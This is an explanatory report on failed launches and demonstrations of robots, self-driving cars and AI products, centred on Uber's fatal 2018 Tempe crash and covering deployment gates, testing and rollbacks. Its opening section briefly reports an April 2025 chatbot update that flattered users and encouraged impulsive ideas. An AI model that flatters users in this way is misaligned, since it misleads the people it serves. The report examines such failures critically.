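# Public failures of robots, self-driving cars and AI products, and what they show about release decisions

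## Demonstrations, launches and the decision to release

Companies that build robots, self-driving cars and AI products sometimes misjudge when a system is ready for an audience or for users. On November 11, 2025, the humanoid robot AIdol hobbled onto the stage of a technology conference in Moscow, tried to wave, lost its balance and fell, according to Meduza's *Russia’s AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025). Euronews' *Russia’s first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025) reports that Vladimir Vitukhin, the head of the company behind the robot, said his team had tested it under various conditions and that weak lighting or a malfunction could have caused the fall.

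When a company demonstrates a robot and it falls on stage, the result is mostly embarrassment. But companies made the same sort of decision when they put a test car on an Arizona road, where it killed a pedestrian, and when they gave ChatGPT users a model that flattered them and encouraged their impulsive ideas. A few terms make such decisions easier to compare.

### Who is exposed, and who can step in

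A *demonstration* shows a system to an audience, live or recorded, under conditions that the system's maker chooses, including the script and the venue. Staff stand close enough to stop it. Spectators are usually not at risk, but OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a robot that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu.

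In a *supervised public test*, the system works among people who did not come to see it, while a trained employee, called the safety driver in a self-driving car, watches and can take over. Other road users share the risk without having agreed to it, and the safety driver can protect them only while paying attention. Uber was running such a test in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when its car hit a pedestrian. The car's design left emergency braking to the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

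A *launch* is the first time people outside the company can use the system. *Full deployment*, which comes later if at all, means that anyone in the intended market can use the system and no employee watches individual rides or conversations.

In practice the stages overlap. Tesla's first paid rides in Austin, in June 2025, were both a launch and a supervised test. ABC News (2025) reported 10 to 20 cars in a limited area, with a safety monitor aboard and remote operators on standby, and Fortune (2025) noted that the invited passengers tended to be Tesla admirers. The Texas Tribune (2026), citing the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker, reported that Tesla had more than 200 cars running with no safety driver by September 2026. That month Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Fortune (2026) noted that passengers therefore have no way to take control in an emergency.

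Chatbots have no equivalent of the safety driver. After release, the user who asked the question is best placed to notice a bad answer, but users often ask because they don't know the answer. The company sees ratings, complaints and usage figures only hours or days later. Updates count as launches too, since a changed model can reach every existing user within a day or two. OpenAI drew that lesson from its trouble with an April 2025 update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem that also describes in unusual detail how a company tests a model.

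### The deployment gate

A *deployment gate* is a decision point that a system must pass before the company exposes more people to it. It has four parts: fixed criteria, evidence on whether the system meets them, someone to make the decision, and the power to hold the release.

A hypothetical company has built a chatbot for a chain of pharmacies. Its own staff have tried the chatbot, and the company now wants to release it to customers of ten shops. Two months before the release, the company sets a written criterion that the chatbot must pass at least 995 of 1,000 test questions about doses on to a pharmacist instead of answering them. For evidence, testers who did not build the chatbot put the questions to the exact version that customers will get. The chief pharmacist decides whether to go ahead, and if she holds the release, the marketing department cannot overrule her, even though its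 advertisements start on Monday.

The chatbot gets 981 of 1,000 questions right. Its failure rate is 1.9 percent, which would look excellent on a slide as 98.1 percent correct. If customers ask 20,000 dose questions a week, about 380 of the answers will be ones the chatbot should not have given. The company's limit would allow 100, so the chief pharmacist holds the release.

Each part matters here. Without a number fixed in advance, 981 passes because it sounds high. If the testers had used last month's version, even a perfect score would apply to a product that nobody is about to release. If nobody is named to make the decision, everyone in the meeting can assume that someone else has checked. And a chief pharmacist who may only advise can't stop the chatbot from being released on Monday.

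A company can have a great deal of evidence about a product and still let only some of it block a release. At the time of the April 2025 update, OpenAI had "blocking" safety evaluations, which could stop a launch and dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress over time, and a model can do badly on that sort of test and still be released. The company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to please and agree with the user, which was the fault that led it to withdraw the update. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, now have written release policies, though these focus on the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons.

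### Tests before a release, and the way back

An *offline evaluation* tests a model on a fixed set of prompts or tasks, such as the pharmacy's 1,000 questions, without real users. Testers can easily repeat it on every new version and compare the scores, but it covers only the cases someone thought to include.

In *red teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A red teamer at the pharmacy company might pose as a worried parent, or ask for a dose in the middle of a question about opening hours. Red teaming can find faults that no fixed set of tests covers, but if testers find nothing for a week, the system may be sound or they may have run out of ideas. OpenAI has both staff and outsiders red team frontier models and products with risky new features.

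In an *A/B test*, a random share of users gets the new version, and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the change. The test can still mislead if the company measures the wrong things. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of them. An A/B test also exposes real people to the new version, so that version needs to pass checks before the test as much as before a launch.

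A *staged rollout* is a release to a small share of users first, which the company widens only if nothing serious appears. Unlike an A/B test, which compares two versions, it is meant to limit the damage from faults. It also catches rare faults because it covers many more sessions than testing does. If a fault strikes one session in 10,000, a thousand test sessions will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). A first stage of 50,000 sessions will contain about five cases, though someone still has to notice them.

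Testing needs enough time as well as enough volume. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic did not catch it in code reviews, automated tests or its staff's own use of the tool. The company has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" (deliberate waits that give slow faults time to appear) for any change that might make the model's work worse.

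A *rollback* returns users to the earlier version after a fault is found. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours. A rollback can't undo what people already did because of the faulty version's answers, or the harm to someone hit by a self-driving car.

### How good the evidence is

Only the Uber crash had a full independent investigation. The NTSB, a federal agency that Congress requires to investigate transport accidents, published its report twenty months after the crash. Its investigators had video of the driver from inside the car and the car's own data, which show that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. They faulted the driver's distraction, Uber's safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, a wider range of problems than any company's account of its own failure covers.

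For a long time, the public record of Tesla's crashes didn't show what had happened in them. Operators of self-driving cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla was the only operator that blacked out every description, until it began disclosing them in May 2026. The descriptions were largely favorable to Tesla, since inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes. They also suggested that at least two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

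There is less evidence about the Cybercab. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, relayed a count of eight crashes in about two months of service. This count can't show whether the car is safer or more dangerous than a human driver without the distance driven and the share of crashes that were Tesla's fault. On launch day, the regulator opened an audit of the data behind Tesla's safety certification (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), but opening an audit doesn't mean it found a problem.

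OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own failures, and their accounts are detailed. The accounts are most believable where they admit something damaging, since a company has little obvious reason to invent that. OpenAI, for example, conceded that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that launching it was "the wrong call". Its explanation of the cause deserves less confidence, because the company called it an early assessment and outsiders cannot check it.

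The dates are better documented for the withdrawal of the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's timeline, and Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the suspension and the government order behind it within hours. Anthropic is an interested party, however, on the question of how serious the underlying problem was. Anyone who read the answers from Google's Bard and AI Overviews could see the errors, but most of what is known about why Google went ahead comes from the company.

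The evidence is weakest for failures on stage. Mark Zuckerberg blamed the Wi-Fi when Meta's smart glasses failed in front of an audience (Lutz, *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo*, 2025). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, later gave a different technical explanation (UploadVR, *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage*, 2025).

After a humanoid collapsed beside a Qualcomm executive at the Computex trade show in 2026, the company said the robot had lowered itself to its knees in a designed "safe-collapse". Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote* (2026) describes a sudden, noisy fall that ended in a backbend. In TechNode (2026), XPeng's chief executive compared his robot's fall to children learning to walk, which does not explain why it fell. Unitree had offered no explanation when Global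 Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) appeared. Incident databases add little. The summary in the OECD entry on the Chinese robots was written by software, and the entry carries a notice warning readers not to treat it as the organization's view.

| Date | System | What failed | Who was exposed | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 18, 2018 | Uber's self-driving test car, Tempe | Car struck and killed a pedestrian | Road users, safety driver | NTSB, after an independent investigation |
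| February 2023 | Google's Bard chatbot, promotional demonstration | False statement about a space telescope | Viewers | Google, briefly |
| May 2024 | Google's AI Overviews in search | False and absurd answers | Search users in the US | Google |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Model flattered and agreed too much | ChatGPT users | The company, in a post-mortem |
| June 2025 | Tesla robotaxi, Austin | A car on the wrong side of the road | Invited riders, road users | A rider, in Fortune |
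| September 17, 2025 | Meta's smart glasses | Two live demonstrations | Audience | Zuckerberg, then Bosworth differently |
| November 11, 2025 | AIdol humanoid, Moscow | Fell while waving | Audience, staff | Its chief executive, tentatively |
| Early 2026 | XPeng's Iron humanoid, Shenzhen | Fell in a shopping mall | Bystanders | Chief executive, with no technical cause |
| March–April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Code | Three changes made its work worse | Users of the tool | The company, in a post-mortem |
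| June 2026 | Neura humanoid with Qualcomm hardware, Taipei | Collapsed on stage | Presenter, audience | Qualcomm, in a short statement |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawn three days after release | All its users | The company; press reports |
| From September 3, 2026 | Tesla Cybercab, Austin | Eight crashes in about two months | Passengers, road users | Press count, in Loynds |
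| October 22, 2026 | Unitree's H2-X humanoid, Hangzhou | Failed a side flip, lost part of a leg | Audience | Nobody, three days later |

### What a list of failures leaves out

Cases like these become known because somebody saw them and passed them on. The Qualcomm robot fell in front of a full room, but the video surfaced online only well after the event, according to TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026). In the meantime, IDC's *Physical AI and Robotics Take Center Stage at Computex Taipei 2026* (2026), an analyst's review of the show, praised Qualcomm's live humanoid demonstration and mentioned no fall, though it may have concerned a different session. If nobody had filmed the fall, it would probably be missing from this report. Robots that fell in rehearsal and models that labs quietly held back are also missing, including cases in which a release check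 worked.

Successful releases are missing from the record too, and that distorts the picture more. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the April 2025 update is famous because it went wrong. If OpenAI released the others on the same kind of evidence, after the same kind of meeting, then the meeting alone doesn't explain the failure.

Studying only failed launches can make deadlines look like a cause of failure even when they have no effect. Suppose companies make 100 launches, 80 against a deadline and 20 without one, and one in ten fails in each group. Eight of the ten failures will have had a deadline, even though deadlines made no difference to the failure rate. Finding out whether deadlines cause failures would require information about the other 90 launches, and companies seldom publish the history of a launch that went well.

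A collection of failures can show how a particular test missed a particular fault, which is useful to anyone who relies on the same test. It can't show how often launches fail or which companies are more careful. It may even mislead readers on the second point, because a company that publishes a frank post-mortem is more likely to be included than one that quietly rolls back an update.

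## Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted the car with an experimental driving system and was testing it on an 11-mile loop. ATG's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, and the car's safety driver had completed it 73 times with the system in control.

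### The last six seconds

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of Herzberg from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
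|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
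| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that one classified as "other" would stay where it was, while she was walking straight across the road. Her earlier positions would have shown this, but whenever her classification changed, the software discarded them and treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

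Labeling the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough either. By default, the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, and it could do so only after tracking them continuously as pedestrians. Uber knew that people jaywalk, and had prepared its safety drivers for it on a closed course with motorized dummies, some of which jaywalked. Drivers also told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

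The software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right 1.5 seconds before impact. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The system registered an emergency and began *action suppression*, which held back braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver when this period began. When the period ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

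### How much braking could have helped

Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s², which takes about 16 mph off a car's speed every second. It had also limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to maximum braking, but the system registered the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

After the suppression ended, the system would brake up to these limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow gently and rely on the safety driver, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

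When the suppression began, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22.3 meters from the point of impact. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from then on, a rough estimate is that it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph (√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s) instead of 39 mph, with a fifth of the energy.

With the jerk limit in place, braking would have helped much less. Braking that grows by 5 m/s² per second takes 2.5*t*² m/s off the speed in *t* seconds. The car would have reached Herzberg after about 1.2 seconds. By then it would have lost less than 4 m/s, so it would have hit her at about 35 mph. The car was already slowing gently for a planned turn, and if the braking had increased from that level, it would have hit her at about 30 mph.

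So removing the one-second pause would not have changed much by itself. Uber would also have had to let the car brake suddenly, and brake even when it could not avoid a crash. Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which by the same arithmetic would have stopped it a meter or two short of Herzberg. That assumes the brakes reach full force instantly, which real brakes don't. But the estimates also ignore the extra time a slower car would have given her to walk clear.

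### The safeguards that Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it took control. Both companies said that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber had solved them by December 2018 by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

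Volvo later simulated how its factory system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Those results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had a reputation to protect. According to its specification, the system could slow the car by up to 28 mph to protect a pedestrian, so a car going 43 mph would slow to about 15 mph at best. But independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British organization, support the general result. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly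 before hitting it. The factory system would very likely have made the crash less severe, and may well have prevented it.

Uber had also removed a second employee from the car, who until the fall of 2017 sat beside the safety driver and recorded the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made the recording simpler, then gave both jobs to the safety driver. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. A spokesperson quoted by Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free*, said that the second employee had been there to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* also lists calling out road signs and spotting abnormal driving among that employee's duties.

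The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining driver more to do, including a task that took her eyes off the road. According to the tablet's records, she wasn't using it, so that task played no part in the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. A colleague in the next seat might have seen Herzberg and would have made it harder for the driver to watch television.

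The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, people's tendency to watch an automated system less closely when it seldom fails. This makes human supervision weaker as the system gets better. Uber had a camera pointed at each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, usually only after someone reported a problem. They already had evidence that the phone ban wasn't working, because between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber had identified 18 safety drivers who broke it. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. It never caught the driver in the Tempe crash, who received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

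The NTSB attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organization handles risk. ATG had more than 1,000 employees and a technical team for system safety, but no safety plan for its operations and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. That duty fell to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. The person who ran the test drives therefore also would have had to stop them. Arizona did not make up for this, since it did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car.

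### The ride planned for the chief executive

In November 2018, eight months after the crash, Business Insider published an account based on interviews with seven current and former ATG employees and on internal emails and documents. Dara Khosrowshahi had become Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017. Matousek, citing the New York Times, reported that Khosrowshahi had considered closing the self-driving program before deciding that it had long-term value. The unit's leaders planned to take him on a demonstration ride, which employees called "Dara's ride", around April 2018 and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year.

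The cars were not performing well enough for either. Matousek reported that they were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, while Waymo had reported more than 5,500 miles in California in 2017 and General Motors more than 1,200. Roads and counting methods differ between companies, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large. Uber was under commercial pressure too. Fortune (2018), also citing the Times, reported that the company had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

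In November 2017, Eric Hanson, a member of the product team, sent out a document asking engineers to measure the rider's experience and allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. A few weeks after that, they restored some of its ability to swerve but not its ability to brake hard.

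Immature software makes a smooth ride hard to achieve, because a car that brakes for every possible obstacle often brakes unnecessarily, while a less sensitive one may ignore something real. Streetsblog LA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relays a report by The Information in which two anonymous sources at Uber claimed that the company had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. The commentary *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that this would matter in a demonstration because most passengers forgive one unnecessary stop, but after three they conclude that the car isn't very good.

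Employees also told Business Insider that Uber had done little testing away from public roads. One called its simulation before the crash "almost nonexistent", although the company had hired a respected simulation engineer that February. Others said that each team ran track tests in its own way, with nobody in charge overall. Uber's internal audit after the crash supports these accounts. According to the NTSB's operations report, the audit recommended that the company "consistently require" new software to pass track and offline tests before it was used on public roads, which suggests that Uber had not consistently required this before.

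Some employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, and one former engineer blamed the bonuses for all of the unit's bad behavior. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had since abolished them. But the company conceded in its own safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". ATG, like the rest of the industry, had counted the miles its cars drove without human help, which can discourage safety drivers from taking over when they should.

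Several people had raised concerns. A couple of days before the crash, a lead safety driver emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, about long hours, poor communication and the switch to one person per car. In the same period, Robbie Miller, a manager, sent an 890-word warning to Meyhofer, other executives and lawyers, according to Corbett (2018), *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. This may be a separate email. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, reports that Miller warned of frequent accidents.

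Uber's leaders had only days to act on these emails, so the emails are weaker evidence against the company than their timing suggests. The objections to the one-person crew are stronger evidence. According to Matousek, around the time of the change, months before the crash, some employees told managers that a driver working alone might find it harder to stay alert.

### Did the ride cause the crash?

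Business Insider's main article says the decision to switch off emergency braking "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss". A companion piece by Matousek and Bort, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, makes the same claim without the "may", but the evidence supports only the more cautious wording.

The engineers gave a safety reason in their email. They wrote that emergency maneuvers were themselves dangerous if the safety driver did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. They also reasoned that if the threat was real, the safety driver would already have stepped in. They wrote this for colleagues four months before the fatal crash, so it can't have been an excuse for it.

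Uber later gave investigators a similar explanation. The NTSB's preliminary report, summarized in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, says the company wanted to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior", which could mean either a dangerous swerve or an uncomfortable one. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says more specifically that Uber feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

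Uber's crash record makes that fear plausible. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. One would expect this if the cars sometimes braked for no visible reason. However, the NTSB did not draw that conclusion, and drivers also rear-end cars that brake normally.

The evidence for a link to Khosrowshahi's ride is also inconclusive. Hanson's limit of one bad experience applied to the year-end demonstration, not to the April ride. The documents that Business Insider described show that the email was sent two days after Hanson's document, but not that the document prompted it. For that, the article relies on anonymous employees, who disagreed. Some thought the unit's leaders wanted to make the car look more advanced than it was, while others blamed poor communication,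 with one team not knowing that another had disabled a feature.

The NTSB's final report doesn't mention the planned ride or the chief executive, and neither of its factual reports on operations and vehicle automation mentions the ride. Business Insider had published its story a year before the final report, so the investigators had time to pursue it. They may never have looked into the ride, so its absence from the reports doesn't refute the story, but the claim remains without independent confirmation. Staff took the story seriously. Business Insider reported that when Khosrowshahi and Meyhofer later appeared before employees, a question about it topped the list with more than 130 votes.

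Most likely, the ride added to the pressure for smooth driving, but false alarms alone gave the engineers enough reason to hold back emergency braking. The ride does not explain why the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, or why supervisors left the driver videos unwatched. The push for more test driving is better documented, because Uber gave it as a reason for the one-person crew. According to Matousek, the fleet's total mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash.

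The engineers' safety reason did not make the decision safe, because it depended on an alert safety driver. Uber had just removed the second person from the car and was barely checking on the one who remained. Each change had a defensible explanation, whether false alarms, radar interference or a simpler tablet. But no one at Uber had both the job of considering the changes together and the power to stop the test drives.

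### What Uber changed, and the end of the unit

Uber stopped all its tests on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test, and in May 2018 the company closed its Tempe operation. It also settled a lawsuit by Herzberg's daughter and husband. Khosrowshahi's ride never took place on a public road. Business Insider attributed this to the crash, though Uber had told Fortune in March that he canceled his April visit for unrelated reasons.

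Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Two employees sat in each car, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber set up a safety department separate from the development teams, and any employee could now ask for a halt to testing.

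The engineers also rewrote the parts of the software that had failed. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it allowed for jaywalking. They removed action suppression, let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the same rough calculation as before, these braking changes alone would have cut the speed at impact to about 23 mph if the car had again detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash.

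Uber expected the better predictions to help far more. It ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This shows that the engineers had fixed the failure they had spent months studying, but it gives little evidence of how the software would handle a different one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it had tested this only at low speed, where false alarms matter less.

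The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks, which Uber expected to complete by 2024. It wanted Arizona to require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and to have experts review each application. It also asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from developers and to evaluate each assessment. Submitting one was voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California. When the NTSB published its report, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

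Before its test cars returned to the road, Uber's self-driving unit was again under pressure to stage a public demonstration. According to documents seen by Business Insider, Meyhofer's senior team heard at a meeting in September 2018 that "we need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". Another developer later acquired the unit, and the NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

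## Smart glasses and humanoid robots that failed on stage, 2025 and 2026

On September 17, 2025, at Meta's Connect event, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the Meta Ray-Ban Display, a $799 pair of glasses with a small screen in the right lens and a wristband that detects finger gestures. Sales were to begin thirteen days later. Two live demonstrations failed that day, and Meta's technology chief later described both as failures of the demo, not of the product. A *demo failure* comes from something that exists only at the show, such as a temporary server, while a *product failure* comes from something that buyers will have too.

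### Two faults at Meta's event

In the first demonstration, the chef Jack Mancuso stood in a kitchen on Meta's campus and asked his glasses for help making a Korean-inspired steak sauce. He was using Live AI, which gives Meta's assistant a continuous view of what the wearer sees. The assistant described the soy sauce and other ingredients in front of him. When he asked what to do first, it kept answering that he had already combined the base ingredients. Mancuso suggested that the Wi-Fi was to blame. Lutz reported that Zuckerberg agreed, joking that after years of work on a technology "the Wi-Fi on the day kinda… catches you".

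Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, ruled out the Wi-Fi as the cause in a question-and-answer session on Instagram (summarized in Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures*). Mancuso's command, "Hey Meta, start Live AI", had played over the venue's loudspeakers and started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had also redirected Live AI traffic to a development server, one meant for its own engineers, to separate the demonstration from public use. According to Slashdot, this redirected everyone on the building's wireless access points, though Meta had planned for the server to handle only the demonstrations. The audience's glasses overwhelmed the server, and Bosworth said, "We DDoS'd ourselves, basically," referring to a cyberattack that floods a server with requests.

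Neither mistake would have mattered much alone. If Meta had redirected only the chef's glasses, its regular public servers would have handled the audience's requests. The development server would have received little traffic if only the chef's glasses had responded to his voice. The rehearsals didn't reveal the problem because, as Bosworth said, fewer people were wearing the glasses.

In the second demonstration, Zuckerberg tried to answer a WhatsApp video call from Bosworth. The ringtone played and the assistant announced the call, but all four of his attempts to accept it failed. According to Information Age, he told the audience that you practice these things "like a hundred times".

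Bosworth traced this failure to a *race condition*, a software fault in which the outcome depends on the timing of two events that the program does not coordinate properly. The display went to sleep just as the first call came in, and the option to answer did not appear even after Zuckerberg woke it. If the call had come slightly earlier or later, the option would presumably have appeared. The fault also blocked the later calls. Bosworth said Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without seeing the bug, but that many tests could easily miss a fault that needs such exact timing.

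### Was it only the demo?

Bosworth's verdict, quoted by Futurism, was "demo fail, not a product fail". He is mostly right about the overloaded server. Buyers' glasses don't depend on it, and few buyers will ever sit in a hall with the 2,500 to 3,000 radios he estimated were running at once.

But the audience's glasses responded to a stranger's voice because the product itself had no voice authentication, so Meta's assistant didn't check that the speaker was the wearer. UploadVR points out that Amazon's, Google's and Apple's assistants can all limit sensitive commands to a voice they recognize. Without that check, one train passenger's command could in principle start Live AI, which uses continuous video, on another passenger's glasses.

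The assistant's wrong answer is harder to classify. An overloaded server would normally respond late or not at all, but the assistant kept giving the same confident reply and, according to Lutz, suggested steps for a sauce that nobody had started. Bosworth did not explain this. UploadVR suggests that the failing server may have returned stored answers from a rehearsal or, less charitably, that Meta may have partly faked the demonstration. The model may also have mistaken a counter full of ingredients for a sauce in progress, which would be an ordinary product failure that could also happen in a home kitchen.

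The race condition looks like a product failure too. It was in the glasses' system software, so unless the pair on stage ran a special version, any buyer whose call arrived at the wrong moment could have run into it. Bosworth told doubters that critics had tried the glasses and found that they worked. Reviewers at The Verge and elsewhere had made video calls with them, and Lutz describes the early coverage as notably upbeat, but a few successful calls can't rule out a fault that Meta missed in a hundred. Bosworth said Meta had since fixed the bug. If it did so before sales began, buyers benefited from the bug's appearance on stage.

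### Falls in Moscow, Miami and Shenzhen

A humanoid robot has to balance actively just to stand, so faults in its sensors, software, motors or power supply can all cause the same kind of fall. A video therefore shows little about the cause, and the public depends on the company's explanation.

AIdol's chief executive, Vladimir Vitukhin, blamed calibration problems as well as poor lighting for the robot's fall in Moscow, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia Humanoid Robot Falls at Debut as 'Shattered' Collapse Exposes Hidden Weakness*. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either cause. Poor lighting is a plausible problem for a robot that relies on cameras, but the team could have discovered it by testing the robot under the stage lights before the event. Vitukhin also said the robot was still in testing and that he hoped the mistake would turn into experience. The state news agency TASS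 later published edited footage of a second demonstration, in which a support kept the robot upright while pieces of its casing from the first fall still lay on the stage. Because of the support, the footage doesn't show whether the engineers understood why the robot had fallen.

Tesla's Optimus robot fell at an event called Autonomy Visualized in Miami in early December 2025. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a video in which the robot knocked some water bottles off a desk while handing them out, moved both hands up toward its head and fell backward. Some viewers thought the gesture looked like a person taking off a virtual-reality headset, and suspected that someone had been controlling the robot remotely and had disconnected.

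Tesla did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions, so this theory rests on the gesture and the company's record. At Tesla's 2024 robotaxi event, people apparently controlled some of the Optimus robots remotely, which the company had not advertised. SlashGear's *Tesla Robot Takes A Tumble After Teleoperator Crashes Out* contrasts the theory with Elon Musk's statement "AI, not tele-operated", which he posted two months before the Miami incident about a video of Optimus practicing martial arts. The statement is therefore not evidence about what happened in Miami.

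If an operator was controlling Optimus, the fall would show that Tesla used remote control at an event about autonomy, and that the robot could not stay upright when the operator stopped controlling it. It would not show how well Optimus works on its own. Investors would want to know whether an operator was in control, since Musk has said that Optimus could account for up to 80 percent of Tesla's value.

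On January 31, 2026, XPeng's humanoid robot IRON walked to the center of a stage in a Shenzhen shopping mall, turned to the crowd, raised an arm and fell on its face (Ngo, 2026, *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*). Staff ran forward too late to catch it. It could not get up by itself, so they carried it away.

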